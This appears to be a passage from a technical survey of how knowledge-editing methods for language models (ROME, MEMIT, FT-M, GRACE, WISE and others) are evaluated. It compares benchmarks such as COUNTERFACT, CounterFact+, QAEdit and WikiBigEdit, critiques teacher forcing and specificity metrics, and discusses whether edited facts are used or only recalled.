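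Researchers who report only the success rates lose the information in the magnitudes. The comparison is still in use: *MoEEdit* (2026), which edits models made up of many specialised sub-networks, defines edit success in this way. (As printed, its specificity formula counts neighbourhood prompts on which the new object wins. That would reward damage, so it is presumably a slip.)

### CounterFact+: mentioning the edited subject first

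COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts also never mention the edited subject, so they don't detect a side effect that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed. They used the ROME editing method to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2. When a text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which comparing "Paris" with "Rome" would miss. The researchers call such edits "loud facts".

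Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For the Darrieux record, "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning with one edit at a time, and these are the neighbourhood scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

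| Model | Editor | COUNTERFACT | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited models also do worse on the longer prompts, so part of every drop comes from the prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, the tendency to repeat a word that has just appeared. The fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scores 0.38 below the unedited model, MEMIT 0.20 and constrained fine-tuning 0.14. Constrained fine-tuning is the worst of the three on COUNTERFACT but the best on CounterFact+.

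ROME's steep drop makes sense because its key represents the subject's name. The model should therefore retrieve the new value whenever the name occurs in a text, and that value can affect how the model processes later words. A prompt that mentions only Montesquieu does not contain that key. COUNTERFACT therefore tests ROME under the conditions in which it is least likely to cause harm, although a person who asks about an edited subject will often go on to ask about something related.

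To catch changes in words other than o and o*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary W. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, P*:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w \in W} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if the edit has changed nothing. Putting the edited statement before the prompt multiplied the divergence on GPT-2 XL by about 22 for ROME and 31 for MEMIT, but by only 1.3 for constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT started so low that it still ended slightly below constrained fine-tuning, so by this measure it is no more disruptive, even though it does worse on the two-way comparison. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that constrained fine-tuning is still not the better editor overall, because it works poorly on paraphrases.

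### Comparing the model with its former self

The KL measure needs no correct answer, since it compares the edited model with the same model before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues that every specificity test should work like this. It finds three faults in tests that rely on a fixed correct answer. The model may have been unable to give that answer even before the edit. It may give the same answer in a different form, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". And the first word of an answer can make the rest probable, whatever the question.

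To measure how common these faults are, the paper puts 2,000 of COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another language model judged that only 51 per cent of the responses agreed with the dataset's answer. On the other 49 per cent, where Llama apparently lacked the fact, it still passed the two-way comparison 81.2 per cent of the time. An editing method therefore gets credit for preserving many facts that the model lacked before the edit.

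A second experiment tests whether the scores respond to damage. MEMIT balances getting the new facts right against preserving the layer's output for other knowledge, and a number λ sets the weight on preservation. The experiment makes 2,000 edits to Llama at once with different values of λ. It measures the KL divergence and top-k overlap, which is the share of the k most probable next tokens that stay in the top k after the edit. With k = 1, this is how often the most probable next token stays the same.

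| Setting | Two-way comparison | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| λ = 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| λ = 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| λ = 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

At the usual setting, the edits change the most probable next token on nearly a quarter of the prompts. The comparison score makes them look almost harmless because it is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's.

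The paper's claim that the older scores correlate only weakly with λ's effect is too strong. It is true of exact-answer accuracy, which has a rank correlation of 0.20 with the size of the disturbance inside the layers (1 would be perfect agreement). But the two-way comparison has a correlation of 0.87 on Llama, 0.97 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Qwen2.5-7B. It puts the settings in roughly the right order but understates the differences between them, to a degree that depends on the model. Its scores span 2.6 points on Llama and 17.3 on Qwen. The test is also partly circular, because λ penalises changes inside the model, so a measure of change will naturally follow it more closely than a measure of correctness. The paper concedes that λ is an imperfect measure and that looking at one token misses much of what a model writes.

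Its test of ten editors on Llama gives a clearer reason to distrust the old comparison score. WISE, which routes queries through a copied matrix, made few of the edits (efficacy 18.0) and left the top token unchanged on 97.7 per cent of neighbourhood prompts. It scored 83.4 on the old measure, lower than eight other editors. PMET, a variant of MEMIT, scored slightly higher, at 83.9, although it changed the top token on almost 39 per cent of those prompts.

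Measuring change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If an edit corrects a wrong answer about a neighbour, or replaces "Ankara" with "the city of Ankara", the overlap falls just as it would for a new mistake. Overlap is good for detecting side effects, but someone still has to read the answers to find out whether they got worse.

### EVK-Bench: adding noise to the prompt

All these tests use prompts that somebody has written. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to test more cases by using inputs that correspond to no text. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 COUNTERFACT prompts, altering the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, which makes 6,000 inputs. It runs each input through the model before and after editing and compares the two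 final internal states by cosine similarity. Embedding stability is the average similarity multiplied by 100. Text stability is the same measure on 5,000 ordinary prompts from COUNTERFACT's attribute prompts.

On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.6 on COUNTERFACT, but its embedding stability was 67.70 and its text stability 75.58. Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust the editors are. However, efficacy is a success rate and the stability scores are similarities between vectors, so the gap between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has established how low a similarity has to be before the model's answers get worse. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score, which had already dropped from 78.72 to 70.08, is the more relevant comparison.

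The new measure, embedding stability, also largely agrees with the neighbourhood score. On both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two measures rank the five existing editors in the same order: AlphaEdit, RECT (another variant of MEMIT), MEMIT, PRUNE and ROME. On Llama-3, the first three are within half a point of each other and change places. If COUNTERFACT's neighbours failed to reveal serious differences between these editors, the two rankings would probably differ more.

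Embedding stability could also penalise an edit for working on rewordings, because its noisy inputs are made from the edit prompt itself. With a little noise, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" may still function as a question about Gazi University, which the edited model should answer differently. Results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this but don't prove it. When they added a constraint to AlphaEdit that holds the model steady on such noisy inputs, the neighbourhood score rose on all three models (from 77.24 to 80.04 on Llama-3, for example), but the paraphrase score fell on each by a little over a point. Text stability avoids this problem because its attribute prompts concern other subjects, whose answers should stay the same.

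The same experiments show how much COUNTERFACT results depend on the number of edits. ROME's efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 100.0 when Meng and colleagues restored the model after each edit. Over the 1,000 rounds of editing by Liu and colleagues, efficacy was 52.9 and the neighbourhood score fell to 52.39.

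## Does the edited model give the answer when it writes freely?

The usual scores on ZsRE and COUNTERFACT are based on answers the tester supplies, not on what the model writes by itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues scored the same edits both ways to find out how much this matters. They used six editors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting from the original model for each edit.

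They also built a new dataset, QAEdit, from existing question sets for testing language models. Its 19,249 items come from Natural Questions (3,610 questions that people typed into Google), TriviaQA (11,313 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI). The edit target is always the correct answer, so the edits correct mistakes rather than insert falsehoods. One item asks "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the target "Horacio Coppola" and the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and identified each question's subject, which editors such as ROME need. Each item tests specificity with a random question from ZsRE, so the test has the same weakness as other tests that use such questions. Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model.

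### Two ways to score one edit

The new protocol is called WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"). It differs from the customary test in four choices:

| Choice | Customary test | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | "Please answer the question", then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of the answer | At the length of the target | At a full stop, a new line or the model's own end marker |
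| Score | Share of tokens that match the target | Correct or incorrect, as judged by GPT-4o-mini |

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" The target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and the edited model still favours Beyoncé, who sang it. If each word counts as one token, teacher forcing goes like this:

| Text after the question, supplied by the tester | Model's next word | Target word | Match |
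|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | no |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

The model scores 3/5, but all three matches came after the tester had revealed part of the answer. When it writes freely, it produces "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores 0.

### The drop from one protocol to the other

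These are the average scores, in per cent, over all combinations of editor and model:

| Dataset | Efficacy, customary | Efficacy, WILD | Paraphrases, customary | Paraphrases, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| COUNTERFACT | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Efficacy falls by 40 points or more on each dataset, so the main cause can't be that QAEdit's questions are harder. (The customary COUNTERFACT figure is a token match here. It is not the two-way comparison that Meng and colleagues designed.)

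The editing methods also rank differently on the two scores. The table below gives efficacy on Llama-3-8B, with the usual score first and the WILD score second. FT-M fine-tunes one layer and trains only on the words of the target answer.

| Editor | ZsRE | COUNTERFACT | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 70.6 | 100.0 → 91.6 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.6 → 82.0 | 99.9 → 87.7 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
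| MEMIT | 98.2 → 80.3 | 99.8 → 88.2 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
| GRACE | 99.9 → 3.6 | 100.0 → 0.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |
| WISE | 85.9 → 9.1 | 80.7 → 21.2 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

GRACE falls from nearly perfect under the customary evaluation to nearly useless under WILD on all three models. On Mistral-7B, ROME has the lowest customary score of the six editors on QAEdit, 84.5, but its WILD score of 55.5 is within a point of the best.

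WILD sometimes gives higher scores. On COUNTERFACT's paraphrases, the scores on Llama-3-8B rise slightly for ROME (from 42.2 to 49.1), MEMIT and FT-M. Many of those prompts are open-ended sentences, and the instruction to answer a question probably steers the model towards naming the object. The judge also accepts correct answers that are worded differently.

### Which of the four choices matters most?

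To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied the choices in turn. The table shows their efficacy figures. Within each half, the test in each row is more realistic than the one above it.

| Prompt | Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Teacher forcing, token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
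| Bare | Free generation cut at target length, token match | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Bare | The same text, scored by the judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Bare | Model stops by itself, judge | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instruction | Teacher forcing, token match | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Instruction | Free generation cut at target length, token match | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
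| Instruction | The same text, scored by the judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Instruction | Model stops by itself, judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

With the bare question, dropping teacher forcing lowers the score by 0 to 14 points, while letting the model decide where to stop lowers it by 43 to 80. With the instruction, dropping teacher forcing lowers the score by more (8 to 38 points), but letting the model decide where to stop still has the larger effect for every editor except GRACE. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe fault because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. That is fair if length is included, since it accounts for most of the drop in these figures. Replacing token matches with the judge's verdict lowers the score by at most 11 points.

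GRACE is different because a few words of instruction apparently move most inputs outside the radius of its saved keys. Its score falls to 41.2 under teacher forcing and to 3.6 when the model writes the answer itself. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both GRACE and WISE mainly to false statements that follow a correct answer. This fits WISE, which drops from 48.2 to 10.8 when the model stops by itself, but it can't explain GRACE, which has only 0.3 per cent of answers right before any surplus text appears.

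The instruction lowers every score under teacher forcing, but in the most realistic rows it raises the scores of four of the five editors. FT-M's score rises from 20.2 to 52.8, probably because a question-and-answer prompt leads the model to end its answer sooner.

### A failed edit or a failure to stop?

The extra text takes several forms. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another was edited to say that Mary Kom was the first woman nominated to India's upper house, but wrote that she "is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics". A third gave the target answer, "April 1st", then continued until it had written "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case: an edited model continued "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language" with "Dutch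 Dutch language Dutch language" and further repetition.

WILD instructs its judge to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, so the Röntgen answer gets the same zero as a wrong name. This is reasonable for someone who wants to deploy the model, since users don't want an assistant that repeats itself. But a zero doesn't show whether the edit put the fact into the model, because it can mean either a wrong answer or a correct one repeated.

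Much of the loss seems to come from the model failing to stop. Adding an instruction to the prompt raises FT-M's score by 33 points without changing the edited weights, so the weights must already have contained the fact in the cases that improved.

In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave edited models a second round of training. The model wrote several complete answers to each edited question, and reinforcement learning favoured those that were accurate, consistent and free of surplus text. On ZsRE, after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this training raised FT-M's efficacy in free generation from 16.6 to 62.9 and AlphaEdit's from 18.7 to 50.4. It raised the unedited model's efficacy only from 2.8 to 5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the edit had stored the facts but the model did not reliably express them.

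Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, and an unedited model almost never produces the target. The comparison with the unedited model therefore shows that the edit made the target likely enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. It doesn't show that the edit alone had fully taught the model the fact, because the second round also rewarded the model for giving the target.

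Some surplus text also gets the fact wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which doesn't tell a reader when April Fools' Day ends. Reporting two numbers would be clearest, one for answers that begin correctly and one for answers that are still correct when the model stops. For ROME with the instruction, these are 78.3 and 55.6. It would also help to know how often the unedited model keeps writing after it states a fact it knows. The QAEdit results can't show this because they cover only questions that the unedited model got wrong.

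### How the metric changes the ranking

Free generation still leaves the tester to decide what counts as a correct text. Pohl and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the same edits, made 16 at a time. One of their editors puts all the new facts in the prompt, and another looks up the four that are most similar to the question. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. These are the results on COUNTERFACT with GPT-J, in per cent:

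| Editor | Two-way comparison | Token match | Target appears in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| All new facts in the prompt | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| Four retrieved facts in the prompt | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |

MEMIT ranks first on COUNTERFACT's own measure, which MEMIT's inventors chose, but third on free text and last on token match. The pattern is the same on GPT-2 XL, the only other model in the study, though both models are small and old. A COUNTERFACT score from one paper is therefore weak evidence of how an editor would compare with others in a paper that scores differently.

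The free-text measure has the opposite fault to WILD's. It counts an output as correct if the target appears anywhere in it, so extra text can make a wrong answer count as right. In one example, the model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament, then mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the test counted this as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false positives start to increase when the output is longer than 30 tokens. Allowing longer outputs gains little on ZsRE anyway, because the model gives the answer almost immediately if it gives it at all.

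A language model can act as judge instead, but some models agree with human raters much less often than others. At 24 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human raters on 90 to 96 per cent of examples, depending on the dataset. Simple string matching agreed on 88 to 92 per cent, and the smaller Mistral-7B on 63 to 76 per cent.

### Questions that the model could already answer

An edited model may also score well because it knew the answer before the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama2-7B without any edit and measured its accuracy at 37.5 per cent on ZsRE, 47.4 on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61.4 on WikiBio, a set of biographies. Constrained fine-tuning raised the WikiBio score to 66.7, a gain of about five points.

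Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, removes this head start. They collected 143,557 Wikidata triples on 26 topics and dropped those with more than one correct object. They then asked three models a question about each remaining triple and listed the ones each model got wrong, which came to 12,000 to 15,000 per model. They sampled about 2,000 from each list, so efficacy before editing is zero. FT-M, which scored almost 100 per cent on the three older datasets, corrected only about 60 per cent of the mistakes on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

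The head start on ZsRE may be smaller than 37.5 per cent suggests. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Huang and colleagues were among those who inherited teacher forcing from earlier code, and teacher forcing gives partial credit to unedited models too. When Li and colleagues let the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct write freely, it got 2.8 per cent of ZsRE questions right. Selecting questions that the model gets wrong, as QAEdit does, is still sound practice.

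GRACE has the highest efficacy in HalluEditBench and almost the lowest under WILD. The results are compatible, because the efficacy questions in HalluEditBench repeat the edit question exactly, which is the one condition in which GRACE works. On reworded, multiple-choice, yes-or-no and reversed questions about the same fact, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. (The unedited models score above zero on these, although they got the original question wrong. Some of that is presumably guessing, since a yes-or-no question leaves only two options.)

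Huang and colleagues also tested whether the edited models kept giving the corrected answer after being told up to ten times that it was wrong. Llama2-7B soon stopped giving it, whichever editor had made the correction, whereas Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B mostly kept giving it when the editor was ROME or MEMIT.

### A thousand edits in a row

All the WILD results above come from models with a single edit. In practice, corrections accumulate, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another without restoring the model. These are the WILD scores, with efficacy first and specificity second:

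| Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 / 7.2 | 45.4 / 20.4 | 22.9 / 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | not tested |
| ROME | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 2.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 / 100.0 | 1.8 / 100.0 | 2.2 / 100.0 |
| WISE | 19.5 / 18.4 | 6.0 / 0.3 | 7.2 / 10.4 |

FT-M is the exception, with an average efficacy of 40.5 per cent. The paper gives an average of 9.3 per cent for the other editors, but that figure includes FT-M; without it, the average is about 2.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M does better because it trains the current model at each step. MEND relies on a network trained for the original model, and ROME and MEMIT use statistics from the original model, which fit less and less well as edits accumulate.

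Despite its success, FT-M makes Llama-3-8B lose almost all the unrelated answers in the test, with a specificity of 0.4 per cent. Its efficacy is also unreliable, falling on the same model to 1.3 per cent after 1,000 ZsRE edits and 8.0 per cent after 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits. GRACE has the opposite problem, since its specificity is perfect but it hardly ever changes an answer.

Making the edits in batches helps only some editing methods. MEMIT does best when all 1,000 edits are made together, and FT-M does best when they are made one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, neither reaches 30 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tested MEMIT on five successive batches of 20 edits. Each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and later batches worked less well than the first.

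Other experiments broadly confirm the failure, but its severity varies widely. Using a similar protocol with 1,000 successive edits, Li and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's efficacy on COUNTERFACT at 61.0 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.0 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, EtCon, scored between 59.6 and 75.1 on Qwen across three datasets. No other editor scored above 16 there, but Li and colleagues were testing their own method.

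Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the damage. They record a layer's internal states for n inputs and find the directions in which these states vary. Along direction k, the typical size of a state is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for that direction. If an edit shifts a state by $c_k$ along it, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

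Where $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small shift is large compared with what the later layers normally receive. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 100 million times the smallest, and a single edit often pushes $R_k$ above 1 in many directions. But a direction that hardly varies may also carry hardly any information. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns relative size, not importance, so it shows where a model could be fragile but doesn't prove that this fragility causes its failures.

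### Half a million changes from Wikidata

A thousand edits is still few compared with the rate at which facts change. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs presented in eight rounds. Before editing, the five models they tested got about 82 per cent of the questions wrong.

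The changes are real changes to a database, but not all of them reflect changes in the world. Many concern recent events, while one question is about who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian poet, presumably because someone had filled a gap in his entry. Both kinds of change matter for keeping a model accurate.

With Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but over the first 10,000 edits its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model. Two general-purpose methods did better. One was retrieval, which stores every question-answer pair outside the model and puts the two pairs most similar to the question in the prompt. It answered almost all the edited questions, which is unsurprising because the store contains those questions and their answers. It also answered 78.6 per cent of the rewordings and 66.2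 per cent of versions in the voice of, say, a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

The other method was continued fine-tuning with LoRA. It worked well for about the first 100,000 edits and then declined, unless Thede and colleagues blended the new weights with the earlier ones after each round. With blending, it started more slowly but stayed stable to the end, and it beat every specialised editor without making answers slower. Neither method helped much with questions that combine two edited facts.

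### Free generation in the papers of 2026

Yang and colleagues traced teacher forcing to the code that accompanied ROME and IKE. Later projects copied it, including EasyEdit, a toolkit that many researchers use to run editors. EasyEdit now supports both teacher forcing and free generation, which makes it easier to switch to free generation.

Besides *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, at least two recent papers have moved from teacher forcing to evaluating free text. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows WILD in generating up to 40 tokens, using the same stopping points and having GPT-4o-mini judge the output. It tests prompts with and without the instruction and uses teacher forcing in only one table. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge grade the model's output from 0 to 5, so an answer that starts well and then goes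 off topic gets partial credit.

*HoReN* (2026) lets the model write freely, but fixes the output at the length of the target and counts matching tokens. This removes teacher forcing but keeps the cut-off, which hid a larger loss than teacher forcing did in the experiments on Llama-3-8B. In those experiments, FT-M scored 100 on bare questions with this kind of test, but 20.2 when the model could stop naturally.

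Judges also differ in how they treat extra text. The judge in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which grades unedited models, accepts a correct answer anywhere in the continuation, even in a later sentence. The endless Röntgen answer would presumably pass under that rule.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that teacher forcing is still widespread. It also criticises the alternative, using judges, because they are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. It says that asking a judge to assess up to 512 tokens introduces bias when the target has fewer than five. A lower limit, like the 40 tokens in *CrispEdit*, would reduce that problem. The paper's other objection, that a model can write the new answer while the old fact remains in its weights, applies to any test that checks only the output.

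## Why reproducing a fact does not show that the model can use it

An edited model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" may now treat English as her first language, or the edit may only have tied the word "English" to her name. In the second case, the model might also complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The main scores on ZsRE and COUNTERFACT can't distinguish these two cases.

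The argument that those scores are weak evidence of use has three premises:

1. Holding a fact includes accepting what obviously follows from it.
2. A model can pass the early tests with nothing more than a link from the subject's name to the edit target.
3. Editing methods optimise nearly the same quantity that the tests measure, so nothing in the procedure favours an edit that does more.

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. Let U mean that the edited model can use the fact, and R that it can only recall it by rote. Then

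$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(R \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid R)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(R)}$$

The cache that Mitchell and colleagues built can only repeat stored answers, yet it succeeded on more than 99 per cent of ZsRE edits. If other forms of rote recall do as well, the first factor on the right is at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so passing the test hardly changes the odds that the model can use the fact. Failing is much more informative, because a model that can use a fact should at least be able to state it.

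### What holding a fact involves

The first premise comes from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which uses "belief" in a modest sense taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even a raccoon has beliefs in this sense, because we can predict what it will do by working out what it takes to be true. The paper adds conditions from the philosophers Newen and Starzak, including that a belief must be able to combine with other information and that whoever has it must show some logical consistency.

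People don't accept everything that follows from their beliefs either. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and treat consistency as a matter of degree, since a strict standard would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely hold. The premise therefore covers only obvious consequences. It also has a practical justification that doesn't depend on any theory of belief, because someone who updates a fact in a model usually wants the model's other answers to take it into account. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark later tested such consequences on a larger scale.

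To measure consistency, Hase and colleagues used pairs of statements from a dataset called LeapOfThought, in which the first statement entails the second. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "A viper has a brain". They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with roughly 100 million parameters, to label statements as true or false. When the unedited model labelled the first statement of a pair correctly, it also labelled the entailed statement correctly 85.6 per cent of the time. When it labelled the entailed statement false, it should also have labelled the first statement false, but it did so only 16.5 per cent of the time.

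They then corrected statements that the model had got wrong, using ordinary fine-tuning (SGD), the KE editor and their own improved version of KE, called SLAG:

| Method | Edited statement correct | Entailed statement correct |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100 | 72.5 |
| KE | 99.8 | 74.5 |
| SLAG | 100 | 75.5 |

Editing can succeed every time and still leave about a quarter of the entailed statements wrong. After ten consecutive edits, SGD and SLAG still scored 100 per cent on the edited statements, but their accuracy on the entailed ones fell to 61.3 per cent for SGD and 50.5 per cent for SLAG. There are only two possible answers, so 50.5 per cent may be no better than guessing.

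These results don't show that the edits produced only rote recall, though. The model got 58.3 per cent of the entailed statements right before the SLAG edits and 75.5 per cent afterwards. Edits that affected only the edited statements would not have produced this gain. Because all of these edits changed "false" to "true", they may also have made the model more inclined to answer "true" in general. Such a general shift can't explain the whole gain, because only about 5 per cent of the model's other answers changed, but a shift limited to statements about the same subject might.

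In a second experiment, Hase and colleagues reversed the model's answers to 8,642 LeapOfThought statements, one at a time, and recorded which other answers changed. Each edit changed about 1,100 other answers on average, and they could see no reason why particular statements were connected. A change in an entailed answer therefore does not by itself prove that the model made an inference, because the same edit may change many unrelated answers.

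RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that more capable models' outputs are generally easier to predict from an inferred belief. The low consistency that Hase and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to today's best models. However, these findings do not establish whether an edit gives such a model a new belief.

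### What ROME optimises

ROME shows how closely an editing method can match the tests. It first looks for a value vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the edit target, and Meng and colleagues define this vector as the z that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{m:=z}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\big)$$

Here m is the output of the chosen feed-forward block at the last token of the subject's name, and m := z means that ROME replaces this output with z while it searches. The weights stay fixed during the search.

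The first term makes the edit target o* likely. For example, the edit prompt p could be "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with "English" as the target. Each $x_j$ is a short random text that the model generated, placed before the prompt so that the edit also works in other contexts. If the model gives "English" a probability of 1 per cent, that prompt adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.02 at 98 per cent.

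The second term limits essence drift. The prompt p′ has the form "Danielle Darrieux is a", and the term grows as the model's next-word predictions move away from those of the unedited model.

ROME then writes the vector into the weight matrix W:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The key $k_*$ represents the subject, and multiplying the new matrix by it gives exactly $v_*$. The update uses the matrix C, which summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, to change the values for other keys as little as possible.

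Each part of the procedure corresponds to one of the three original questions. The search for z uses the same prompt as the efficacy test, so efficacy is in effect a score on training data. The random texts help the edit hold when the context changes, and perhaps when the wording does, while C protects other subjects. Neither formula has a term for the consequences of Darrieux's mother tongue being English.

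ROME computes the key as an average over texts that end with the subject's name, so the key contains nothing about the relation. GPT models process text from left to right, so words after the name can't affect the model's internal state at the name. The prompts "Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux is not" therefore retrieve the same value. Later layers can still combine that value with "not", but ROME computes the value using only a prompt without that word.

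An edited model may still be able to use the fact. Ordinary training also rewards only next-token prediction, yet models learn much from it that nobody specified. The edited GPT-2 XL connected Liberty Island with Loch Lomond, although ROME's objective did not require it to. The match between objective and test is only a reason to test for such connections rather than assume they exist.

Training an editor on a fact's consequences doesn't necessarily help either. When Hase and colleagues added entailed statements to SLAG's training objective, success on such statements fell by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of 7.2, so the change had no detectable benefit. They ran this comparison on only one trained model.

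### Don't paraphrases already rule out rote recall?

Paraphrases rule out one kind of rote recall, in which the edit works only for a particular sentence. But every paraphrase still names the subject and has the edit target as its right answer, so a model that had learned only a link from the name "Danielle Darrieux" to the word "English" would pass however the tester phrased the question.

The neighbourhood prompts don't detect such a link either, because they name somebody else. Detecting it takes a prompt that names the subject but has a different right answer:

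| Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Does a bare link pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English | yes |
| Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of | English | yes |
| The mother tongue of Montesquieu is | French | yes |
| Danielle Darrieux worked as an | actress | no |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | any other language | no |

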